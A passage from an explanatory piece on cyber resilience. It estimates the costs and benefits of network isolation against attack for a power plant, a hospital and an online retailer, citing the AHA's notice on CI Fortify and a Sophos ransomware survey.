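The power plant has the strongest case for permanent isolation because its turbine controls need little from outside and a government might want to damage them. Suppose the plant faces a 1% yearly chance of an attack that would cost $50 million, and would get a useful warning before 40% of such attacks. If both kinds of isolation work perfectly while in force, permanent isolation is worth up to $300,000 a year more than isolation on demand, which would not stop the other 60%. It makes sense to keep the link to the grid operator in normal times because the grid has to balance supply and demand constantly, but staff should practise taking instructions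 by telephone.

A hospital has more to lose by disconnecting. Doctors need test results from outside laboratories, and an ambulance may bring in a patient whose records are elsewhere. If a hospital sees 1,000 patients a day and working without online records adds five minutes to each visit, staff lose about 83 hours a day, or ten people's working time. The hospital may also treat some patients wrongly because it lacks their history. But a hospital that can't disconnect its scanners and records may lose them all to one ransomware attack. In its notice about CI Fortify, the American Hospital Association (AHA, 2026) stressed that isolation could let essential services continue during an emergency instead of shutting down completely. For a hospital, that means rehearsing with paper forms and keeping a recent offline copy of patients' allergies and prescriptions.

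The online retailer can't isolate its shop without closing it. If it sells $100 million of goods a year and keeps 30% after paying for them, each day offline costs about $82,000. Three weeks of isolation would cost as much as the average ransomware recovery in Sophos' survey. It would do better to spend the money on fast patching, round-the-clock monitoring and offline backups. It might still want to be able to disconnect its warehouse machinery, so that staff can keep packing existing orders while engineers remove an intruder from the shop.
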